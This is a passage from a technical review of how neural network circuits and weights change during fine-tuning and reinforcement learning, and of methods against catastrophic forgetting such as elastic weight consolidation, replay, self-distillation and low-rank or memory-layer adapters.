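Stability also differed between tasks and models. Larger models tended to keep the same components for longer. The components of the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name could change considerably even late in pretraining.

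### Whether it is still the same circuit

If a new head takes over name-moving, the circuit has different parts but runs the same algorithm, so it is debatable whether the old circuit has survived.

Whether the circuit counts as fixed depends on the purpose. An explanation of how the model arrives at "Mary" remains correct after the swap. But a developer's tool for monitoring the first name-mover head would have stopped working at 30 billion tokens, and the developer couldn't have noticed from the model's answers, which stayed the same.

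The level of detail in the description of the algorithm also matters. "The model picks the name that occurs once" only restates the task, so it would be true of any model that succeeds. The steps that Tigges and colleagues traced are a more meaningful test, because a model could have solved the task using different steps.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranks every edge by an importance score for each of two circuits and treats the circuits as equivalent if the rankings correlate strongly enough. Sun applied this to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that added numbers of one to eight digits, which makes 64 combinations of lengths. When the required correlation was 0.4, all 64 combinations counted as sharing one circuit. At 0.6 there were about five families of circuits, and close to 1 each combination had its own circuit.

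The number of circuits therefore depends partly on the chosen threshold, although the differences between them aren't arbitrary. The model used noticeably different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and its accuracy could differ by more than 20 points between the two orders. Sun's measure compares circuits edge by edge, so it would count a swap of heads as a change even if the algorithm stayed the same.

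### Fine-tuning on a familiar or an unfamiliar task

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether a circuit survives fine-tuning. Given a list of the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q"), the model had to name the contents of one. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of that model.

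| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, low-rank adaptation | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1 per cent at most, so the result isn't something any 72 heads would produce.

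The heads also worked the same way in all four models, mainly tracking the position of the correct object in the list. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt about the third box into a prompt about the first, the model tended to name the third object in the new list. Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved the last group of heads, which fetch the object. Copying the output of those heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. A new search in Goat and FLoat found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

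But Llama could already do the task fairly well, and nobody had trained Goat or FLoat on boxes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that fine-tuning usually has to teach a model something it does badly, so they chose five kinds of mathematical problem on which Pythia-1.4B scored poorly. For example, low-rank adaptation raised its accuracy at continuing number sequences from 16 per cent to as much as 93 per cent.

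At each saved stage of fine-tuning, the researchers kept the 5 per cent of edges with the highest scores. These circuits had a faithfulness above 80 per cent on most tasks, both before and during fine-tuning. The exception was addition and subtraction, at 77.5 per cent before fine-tuning. On versions with larger numbers, faithfulness stayed above 70 per cent.

They measured how fast the circuits changed by counting the nodes or edges that differed between each stage and the next, averaging the counts, and dividing by the number in the initial circuit. If a circuit starts with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges, and 6 nodes and 150 edges change per stage, the rates are 6 and 15 per cent. In the three tasks they highlight, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Full fine-tuning and two larger models showed the same pattern, and the changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off. Most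 of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers changed little.

Edges change more than nodes partly because of how circuits are defined. A node leaves the circuit only when all its edges do, so a circuit can replace many edges without losing a node. Small fluctuations in score may also move edges near the cut-off in and out of the circuit.

One experiment suggests that edge changes can still help in choosing where to add trainable weights. Wang and colleagues added weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. The model reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5 per cent when five random layers received the same number of extra weights.

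The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Prakash and colleagues compared attention heads and their roles, so they could have missed new connections between the same heads. Their model also had a working mechanism before fine-tuning. So did the small models of Jain and colleagues, which kept an old counting skill under a thin wrapper. Fine-tuning probably reuses a mechanism that already works and rewires the network more when there is none, but nobody has yet tested this by varying the starting skill while keeping the model and the method the same.

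### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of their weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

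The changed weights were spread fairly evenly through nearly every layer. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with the unchanged weights frozen, the model performed at least as well on average.

They attribute the effect mainly to training on data that resemble the model's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar data left only about 7 per cent. Removing the KL-divergence penalty made almost no difference.

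The main dispute is about rounding. Language models usually store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 is lost in rounding. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, a weight moves by roughly a millionth per step. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these steps add up, but it would take about 60 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value.

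*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that gradients reach weights throughout the model, but rounding hides most of the resulting changes. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of a small Qwen model's stored weights changed per step. These findings fit what Shenfeld and colleagues saw with a more precise number format.

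But rounding can't explain everything, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same format and changes most weights. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a test suited to bfloat16. Mukherjee and colleagues had ignored changes below 0.00001, but bfloat16 can store finer changes in weights smaller than about 0.002. In the new count, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 19 per cent. The contrast remained, but it mostly reflected how far the weights had moved, since the apparent sparsity largely disappeared at a higher learning rate.

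Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model itself influences which weights change in later training. They compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting point, using different data and methods. In one layer, about 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with roughly 43 per cent expected by chance. Rounding could produce some of this overlap, because a small update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, and all five models started with the same small weights.

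Two models may change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning were almost at right angles in nearly every layer, so the direction of one update gave almost no information about the direction of the other.

How much of a network has changed also depends on the threshold. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the original weights in its group. By that definition, 200 steps of reinforcement learning changed none of a model's 14 billion weights.

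It is a separate question whether some weights matter more than others for learning. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how strongly a model's own output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. This quantity, the Fisher information F, limits the average gradient g that the weight can receive:

|g| ≤ c√F

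Here c depends on the training signal. If one weight has a ten-thousandth of another's Fisher information, its limit is a hundredth as high. Before training a small Qwen model on mathematics, the researchers froze all but the 0.1 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher information. The model still achieved 85 per cent of the improvement from full training. With 5 per cent of the weights trainable, it achieved 99 per cent. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

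Other weights might also have worked. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports a similar test with on-policy distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's scores for the student's own answers. Training all the weights reached 35.5 per cent accuracy. Training only the weights that full training had changed reached 35.1 per cent, and training a random set of the same size reached 32.9 per cent.

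These studies show which weights change, but that does not establish which circuits stay fixed. Even if only 5 per cent of the weights change, those weights are spread over nearly every layer, so most circuits probably contain some of them. A circuit whose weights do not change can also behave differently if its inputs from earlier layers change.

### Critical learning periods

Some early experiences have lasting effects on the brain. If surgeons remove a baby's cataract too late, the child's vision may never develop fully, even though the eye now works. In a paper first posted in 2017, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported a similar effect in artificial networks that they trained on blurred photographs and then on sharp ones. The effect persisted even though the training on sharp photographs was long enough for a fresh network to learn the task well.

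The networks recovered if the blur ended early, but if it lasted too long, their accuracy stayed lower however long they then trained on sharp images. In the worst cases, they made about three times as many errors as a network that had never seen blur. Blur also did less harm when it came later in training.

Turning the photographs upside down early in training had no lasting effect. An upside-down photograph keeps the edges and fine texture that blurring removes. The networks could apparently reuse these basic features when the images changed, but had trouble learning them late in training.

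Achille and colleagues also used Fisher information, here to measure how strongly the layers depended on their connections. It rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the strong connections formed in that early phase seemed to change little afterwards. This is the clearest case of a network's learning being hard to change because of when it happened. But the lasting damage was to overall accuracy, and the experiments didn't identify individual circuits that resisted change. They also used image networks trained from scratch, so they don't show that what a language model learns first is the hardest to change.

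### Whether the search methods create the stability

Circuits may look stable because of how researchers search for them. Tigges and colleagues first worked out the algorithm in the finished model, then checked earlier stages of training for the same steps. A different algorithm running alongside it would have shown up only as a lower score, and a score just above 50 per cent is low enough that one could have been present.

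The faithfulness threshold causes a similar problem. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right answer, and either one alone retains 80 per cent of the model's performance. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit may return only one of them. If training then destroys the other route, the circuit looks unchanged. If training instead makes the other route slightly more efficient, the search may return that route, and the circuit looks new even though almost nothing has changed. Sun cites earlier work showing that the circuit a search returns can depend heavily on the performance measure and the threshold.

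The studies partly answer this objection. Prakash and colleagues ran separate searches in Goat and FLoat and recovered most of Llama's circuit, so the overlap probably didn't come only from reusing the old list of heads. Wang and colleagues altered 10 to 90 per cent of their test examples and searched again. The trained models' circuits changed less than those of a random network, but this doesn't establish how much of the change during fine-tuning was noise. A stronger test would repeat the search several times at each stage with different examples, and count a change as real only if it was larger than the differences between those repeats.

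### Finding a fact and editing it

Even when researchers correctly locate where a model stores something it has learned, that location may be a poor guide to changing it. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this for facts such as the city where a landmark stands. A common way to locate such a fact is to add noise to the model's representation of the landmark's name, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, researchers infer that the layer is important for storing the fact.

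Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of various layers to make the model give a different answer. An edit's success was almost unrelated to how important the layer had appeared in the first test. The choice of layer predicted success far better.

This makes sense if the restoration test shows where information passes through the network. Suppose layer 5 retrieves the city and layer 15 passes it on. An edit to layer 15 can replace the city with another, even though the original fact is still in layer 5. Wang and colleagues had more success using location to choose layers, but they chose the layers where fine-tuning had already changed the circuit, which is a more direct guide to where further training can help.

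Freezing the attention heads in a skill's circuit preserves their weights but may not protect the skill, because further training can still change the heads' inputs or cause a later layer to override their output.

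## Protecting old learning with penalties and rehearsal

Freezing a weight protects it completely but stops the network from using it to learn anything new. Gentler methods leave every weight trainable. A developer can penalise changes to the weights that old tasks depend on, or have the network rehearse old tasks while it trains on the new one. Self-distillation, a more recent method, needs no old data and changes how the model learns the new task.

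### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It penalises moving each weight away from its old value, and the penalty is stronger for weights that matter more to the old task. The idea comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons strengthen and stay strong through later learning, and the mouse loses the skill if those connections are erased.

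The formula comes from asking which weights are most probable given the data from both tasks. If the data for tasks A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the loss on B with its sign reversed. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect training. The middle term contains all the information that A's data provide about the weights. If a developer could store that term, they could train the network on B without A's data and still take A fully into account.

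For a real network, the middle term is far too complicated to calculate. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on wᵢ*, the value the weight had after task A. The curve is narrow for weights that A depends on heavily and wide for the others. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so finding the most probable weights means minimising:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

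Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which near a minimum equals the curvature of A's loss along that weight. In the two-weight network, Fᵢ is the square of the weight's input.

In the earlier example, task A maps (1, 0) to 1 and leaves the weights at (1, 0), so F is (1, 0). Task B maps (1, 1) to 0. With λ = 1, the penalised loss is:

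½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½(w₁ − 1)²

Both terms are zero at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. Plain training on B ended at (0.5, −0.5). B's data lacked the information that A depends only on the first weight, and F adds it.

The penalty doesn't prevent all damage during training. At the start, the first weight is at its old value, so the penalty exerts no pull on it. One step at a learning rate of 0.5 therefore moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5) and halves the output for A. Later steps pull the first weight back, and the output for A returns to 1.

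### When the penalty blocks a shared solution

Now suppose that A maps (1, 1) to 1 and training has left the weights at (0.5, 0.5). Both inputs are 1, so F is (1, 1). B maps (1, 0) to 0. The weights (0, 1) solve both tasks, but with λ = 1 the penalised loss is:

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

Its minimum is at (0.25, 0.5). The output for A drops from 1 to 0.75, and the output for B is 0.25 instead of 0, so the network gets both tasks wrong. Changing λ only shifts error from one task to the other, and the two errors always add up to 0.5. With λ = 9, for example, the output for A is 0.95, but the output for B is 0.45.

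The method fails here because it ignores how the weights depend on each other. Task A only requires the two weights to add up to 1, so lowering the first by 0.5 does no harm if the second rises by 0.5. The penalty still adds up the two changes as if each did separate damage. The loss at (0, 1) is therefore 0.25, four times the loss at (0.25, 0.5).

A more exact penalty would use the full matrix of curvatures, which also has an entry for each pair of weights. In this example, the penalty would be half the square of the sum of the two changes, which is zero at (0, 1). But for a model with a billion weights, the matrix would have a billion billion entries. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

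### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation on images of digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all the weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned many tasks in sequence, and its error rate rose only modestly. When the scramblings were very different, the network used separate weights for each task in its early layers but shared weights near the output, where all the tasks use the same ten labels.

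The researchers then trained a single network on ten Atari games in random order, returning to each game several times. A total score of 10 meant at least human level on every game. Without the penalty, the network never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. With the penalty, it learned several, though it didn't match ten separate networks each trained on one game. The researchers suggest that their approximation of each weight's importance may be part of the reason. The system also had a separate store of recent experience for each game, some weights specific to each game, and software that recognised which game was being played, so the result doesn't show how well the penalty works alone.

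A simpler experiment showed that such protection can also reduce how much a network retains. A linear network with 1,000 weights learned random patterns one after another. Elastic weight consolidation preserved more patterns than plain gradient descent when the number of patterns was close to the number of weights, but fewer when it was well above that. Each new pattern strengthened the penalty on changing the weights, which lowered the effective learning rate and left later patterns with weaker traces.

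### Replay

Replay, which keeps old examples in the training data, solves the case in which the penalty failed. If training alternates between B and the old example of A, one step each at a learning rate of 0.5, the weights reach about (0.03, 0.97) after ten rounds and continue towards (0, 1). Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the old example, so the second weight can make up for changes in the first.

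Replay requires keeping old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data would grow with each one. But a small sample can help a great deal. In *FOREVER* (ACL 2026), Feng, Wang and colleagues kept only 2 per cent of each task's training data. They trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on three sequences of language tasks, using low-rank adaptation for every method. The table shows the average score on all the tasks after training on the last one.

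| Method | 5 classification tasks | 15 tasks in a long sequence | 15 text-generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Training on all the tasks together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Replay beat the penalty by a wide margin on the first two sequences but only narrowly on the third.

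### When to rehearse

FOREVER is Feng and colleagues' method for timing replay. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so a common schedule for human learners is to review new material after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. FOREVER uses the same schedule but measures time by how far the model's weights have moved. One "day" is the distance they move in the first 24 training steps on a new task. If each of those steps moves the weights by 0.1, a day is a distance of 2.4. Once the steps have shrunk to 0.05, a day takes 48 steps.

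The experiment compared several schedules with the same total amount of replay, using one order of the 15 text-generation tasks. A backward transfer closer to zero means less forgetting.

| "Days" on which replay occurs | Average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 | 41.5 | −3.2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 40.9 | −3.6 |
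| The first schedule reversed | 37.2 | −7.8 |

In tests of FOREVER, early and frequent rehearsal with growing gaps worked best. The human schedule had no clear advantage over simply doubling the gaps, which gave almost the same score and slightly less forgetting. Measuring days in training steps instead of with FOREVER's own clock lowered the average score to 41.3, so the clock helped a little. FOREVER also penalises changes to the weights during replay. Without this penalty the score fell to 39.9, so FOREVER's lead over other replay methods is not due to timing alone.

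Feng and colleagues concede that weight movement is only an indirect sign of forgetting, and it predicted forgetting poorly in the experiments in *RL's Razor*.

### Replay without old data

A developer who fine-tunes a model that another company has released usually can't get its pretraining data. Language models offer a way around this, because they can generate text similar to what they were trained on. *Forgetting in Language Models* tests this kind of self-generated replay in its simplest form. Before the new training starts, the researchers freeze a copy of the model and have it write text, starting from nothing but a marker that opens a document. The model then trains on:

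L = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the usual next-token loss on the new data. L_replay can be the same loss on the generated text, or the KL divergence between the frozen copy's probabilities and the new model's at each token.

On generated text, both versions push the model in the same direction on average, but the KL version is less noisy. Suppose the frozen copy would continue a sentence with "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent. Each generated text continues with only one of these words, and the next-token loss pushes the model entirely towards that word, so the pushes average out to the 80/20 split only over many texts. The KL divergence pushes the model towards that split every time.

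The researchers pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Plain fine-tuning improved its mathematics but made it worse at predicting the general text. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, which worked equally well with generated text and real pretraining text. It forgot slightly more with next-token replay. With low-rank adaptation, the model learned less and forgot more than with plain fine-tuning, so limiting what a model learns doesn't necessarily protect what it already knows.

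They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. Given only the opening marker, the model still produced text like its pretraining data, even though its later training had been on conversations. This text included the title of a clinical trial, a passage on Cinderella and some Python code. Applying the KL penalty to such text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

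Llama's pretraining data isn't public, so the researchers also tried substituting data from another open model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty worked just as well on that text, but next-token replay on it caused more forgetting than no replay. A likely reason is that next-token replay made Llama learn new texts, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions on them to stay the same.

Self-generated replay can't add capacity to a network that has none to spare. In one study, a model with 6 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens (about 17,000 per weight), could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. When trained on only 20 tokens per weight, the same model improved its Spanish without that loss. In a related experiment, strong KL penalties reduced forgetting, but small or heavily trained models then failed to reach the target in Spanish even after 100 passes through the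 data.

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights and a single new task, so they provide little evidence about long sequences of tasks in large models. Replaying text from the frozen copy can also make outdated facts harder to correct, because that text reflects only what the old model had learned.

### What replay leaves out

A sample of old data covers only some of a model's abilities. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested whether rehearsing a few tasks also protects others. They taught a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to classify a text's stance and measured the effect on four old tasks that were not rehearsed.

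| Replay during the new training | Average change on the four other tasks |
|---|---|
| None | −4.3 points |
| One old task | −4.0 points |
| Four old tasks, stored examples | +0.9 points |
| Four old tasks, generated examples | +1.1 points |

In all four cases, the model gained almost 28 points on the new task. Rehearsing one task barely helped the others, but rehearsing four different tasks prevented the average loss. Generated examples worked at least as well as stored ones.

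A model may also be able to choose what to rehearse. In one experiment by Cho and colleagues, the new task was answering medical questions, and the replay could cover only two of the four tasks. They told the model about the new task and then had it pick the two. It kept 95.7 per cent of its correct answers on the other tasks, compared with 92.9 per cent when the two were picked at random. Two smaller models gained nothing from choosing.

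In these comparisons, replay examples were added to the new examples. When Cho and colleagues instead fixed the total at 256 examples and used 59 of them for generated replay, the largest drop on any other task shrank from 1.6 to 0.7 points, but the gain on the medical questions also shrank, from 1.2 to 0.5 points. These figures are averages of only two runs.

### Self-distillation step by step

Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes little forgetting, but it needs a way to score them. Often a developer has only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, convert such examples into on-policy training. One model acts as both student and teacher, and each training step goes as follows:

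1. The student, which has only the question in its prompt, writes an answer.
2. The teacher gets the question, an expert's example answer and a request to respond in its own way. It writes nothing. The software runs the student's answer through it and records which probabilities the teacher would have given to each next token.
3. Gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token.
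4. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way, such as 2 per cent, towards the student's.

The model therefore trains on text that the student wrote. The expert's answer appears only in the teacher's prompt, whereas supervised fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce it word for word.

Suppose a user asks for the weather in Oslo and the student is about to call a tool. The student gives a web search a probability of 60 per cent and the weather service 30 per cent. The teacher has been given an example that calls the weather service, so it gives that option 90 per cent. The training step raises the student's probability of calling the weather service, even if the student wrote "search" in its own answer.

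The slow change in step 4 mattered. A teacher with frozen weights kept training stable, but the student learned less because the teacher never incorporated what the student had learned. When the current student served as its own teacher, small random changes compounded and training became unstable.

The method assumes that an example in the prompt improves the model without changing its behaviour much. On a test of tool use, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42 per cent of the problems without an example and all of them with one. Its outputs with the example had a KL divergence of 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* implies that training towards a target closer to the original model should cause less forgetting.

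### What the model retained

Shenfeld and colleagues trained separate copies of the Qwen model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. Each table cell gives the score on the new task, then the average on six older tests of knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. "Repair" means further training in which the fine-tuned model learns from the original model on general prompts.

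| Model | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1, 65.5 | 42.9, 65.5 | 30.1, 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2, 53.4 | 63.2, 56.0 | 35.5, 60.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and repair | 66.0, 60.2 | 63.1, 63.7 | 35.6, 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2, 64.5 | 70.6, 65.4 | 40.2, 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned the most in all three cases and lost at most one point on average. One score fell further. After the chemistry training, instruction following dropped from 74.3 to 66.8, though supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 35.3. When a single model learned all three skills in sequence, self-distillation largely preserved the earlier ones, while supervised fine-tuning lost each skill soon after training moved on to the next.

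Self-distillation can also preserve a model's tendency to reason at length before it answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which has this tendency, was trained on medical examples that contained no such reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its accuracy from 31 to 24 per cent. With self-distillation, its responses stayed at about 4,200 tokens and its accuracy rose to 44 per cent.

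Shenfeld and colleagues' results on new facts seem to conflict with those of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning on varied examples did better than distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025. After self-distillation, the model answered 89 per cent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. But the teacher's prompt included both the article and a worked answer. With the article alone, self-distillation reached only 75 per cent. O'Neill and colleagues gave their teacher just the fact, which may explain much of the difference. They also taught the facts one at a time, which gave later facts more chances to displace earlier ones.

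Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a mathematical account of why self-distillation causes less forgetting. They treat reasoning as a walk through a network of possible steps, most easy and a few hard. The teacher gets a hint that lists only the hard steps of a correct solution. They prove that self-distillation changes the model's choices only at those steps, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the whole solution changes them at every step, including easy ones that other tasks share. The proof assumes that related tasks never conflict at a hard step, which Uemura and Suzuki call a strong assumption. The proof also implies that self-distillation leaves the model's old errors on easy steps largely uncorrected.

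Staying close to the original model also has a practical drawback. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. Self-distillation also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but better by four points with 7 billion and by seven points with 14 billion. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

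### Memory, compute and what each method resists

| Method | What it must store | Additional computing | What it resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | An old value and an importance score for every weight | One more pass over each task's data | Changes to weights that mattered before |
| Replay of stored examples | Some of the old data | Training on every replayed example | Worse answers on the rehearsed tasks |
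| Self-generated replay with a KL penalty | A frozen copy of the model | Writing the text, then running both models on it | Changed predictions on text the old model would write |
| Self-distillation | A second, slowly changing copy of the model | About 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning | Large changes in how the model answers the new questions |

The penalty takes little computation to apply once the importance scores exist. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* notes that calculating the scores takes an additional pass over the training data, so a developer has to calculate them while the old data are still available. Someone who receives only the finished model can't calculate them exactly. The memory needed for the penalty doesn't have to grow with the number of tasks, because the penalties from several tasks can be added into one penalty per weight.

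Replay takes more compute during training, but a smaller amount of it may be enough. *Forgetting in Language Models* normally used one replayed example for every four new ones. Replay also allowed training at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so the model reached the same result in fewer steps. Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning because the student has to write an answer to every question.

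The methods also differ in which changes they allow. Elastic weight consolidation can block a harmless change in the weights, as it did in the two-weight network. Replay lets the weights change in any way that keeps the outputs on the rehearsed text good. Self-distillation doesn't check old tasks, so a developer who uses it has to test the old abilities separately. It protects those abilities only to the extent that a small change on the new task goes with a small change elsewhere. This pattern has held in many experiments, but nobody has fully explained it.

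## Dividing learning between fast and slow parts

Penalties, replay and self-distillation all store new learning in the same weights as old learning. Another approach is to give a system one part that changes quickly and holds what is new, and a second part that changes slowly or not at all.

### Complementary learning systems

The idea comes partly from brain research. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals have two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, can store an episode after a single experience. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, slowly learns what many episodes have in common. A driver needs the hippocampus to remember where she parked this morning, and the neocortex to know what car parks are generally like.

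To show why one system wouldn't be enough, they trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. When the network trained on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. When the penguin facts were mixed with the old ones, it learned more slowly but forgot little. On this theory, the neocortex therefore has to learn slowly from a mixture of old and new, while the hippocampus holds new episodes and replays them to the neocortex, partly during sleep. The effects of hippocampal damage fit the theory fairly well, since people with such damage struggle to form new memories of events but keep many old ones.

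In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection in a network a slow weight and a fast weight that faded. After new training had damaged some old associations, rehearsing a few of them brought back the rest, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the damage. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes the general principle as updating fast weights on only the most relevant data and slow weights on all of it.

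### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation is the most common way to add a small trainable part to a language model. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with:

W + BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r is the rank. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

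In a layer that connects 2,048 units to 8,192 others, W has 2,048 × 8,192 weights, or about 16.8 million. An adapter of rank 32 has 32 × (2,048 + 8,192), or 327,680 weights, about 2 per cent as many. At rank 256 it would have 2.6 million, about 16 per cent.

Having fewer parameters limits what the adapter can do. With rank 1, B might be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 0, 1). Their product has the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). The second row is twice the first, so the adapter can detect only one pattern in the input, and it adds twice as much to the second output as to the first. A higher rank lets it detect more patterns.

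*Modeling Rapid Contextual Learning in the Visual Cortex* (2025) uses such adapters as fast weights in a model of the brain. The visual cortex can become measurably sensitive to the wider context of an image after about 25 exposures a day over a few days. In the model, the adapters represent this rapid change and the frozen weights represent stable knowledge.

Freezing W doesn't prevent forgetting while the adapter is in use. Suppose the two-weight network keeps its task A weights frozen at (1, 0) and learns task B with an additional pair that starts at (0, 0). Training moves the additional pair to (−0.5, −0.5). The sum is then (0.5, −0.5), and the output for A falls to 0.5, as it did without freezing. But a developer can now remove the additional pair to get the old network back.

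A developer can also keep a separate adapter for each task, which prevents forgetting completely as long as the system can select the right adapter for each question. Selecting the adapter is easy for translation and programming, but much harder for thousands of unrelated facts. O'Neill and colleagues merged each adapter into the model before teaching the next fact, so their models couldn't switch back to an earlier adapter.

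### Sparse memory fine-tuning

An adapter affects every input. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, instead trained a memory layer, in which each input uses only a few weights. The layer is a large table of slots, each with a key and a value, which are both lists of trainable numbers. It compares its input with the keys, selects the slots that match best, and outputs a weighted average of their values. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the researchers replaced one feedforward layer with a table of a million slots. Each of the memory layer's four heads used 32 slots per token.

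Training all the slots that a new fact used still caused catastrophic forgetting. Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, so the researchers wanted to update only those specific to the new fact. They scored each slot i with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (slot i's share of all lookups in this batch) × log((N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

N is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose one slot receives 0.5 per cent of the lookups and appears in 9 background batches. With the natural logarithm, its score is 0.005 × ln(1001/10), or 0.023. Another slot receives 1 per cent of the lookups but appears in every background batch. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1), which is zero, so training does not change it.

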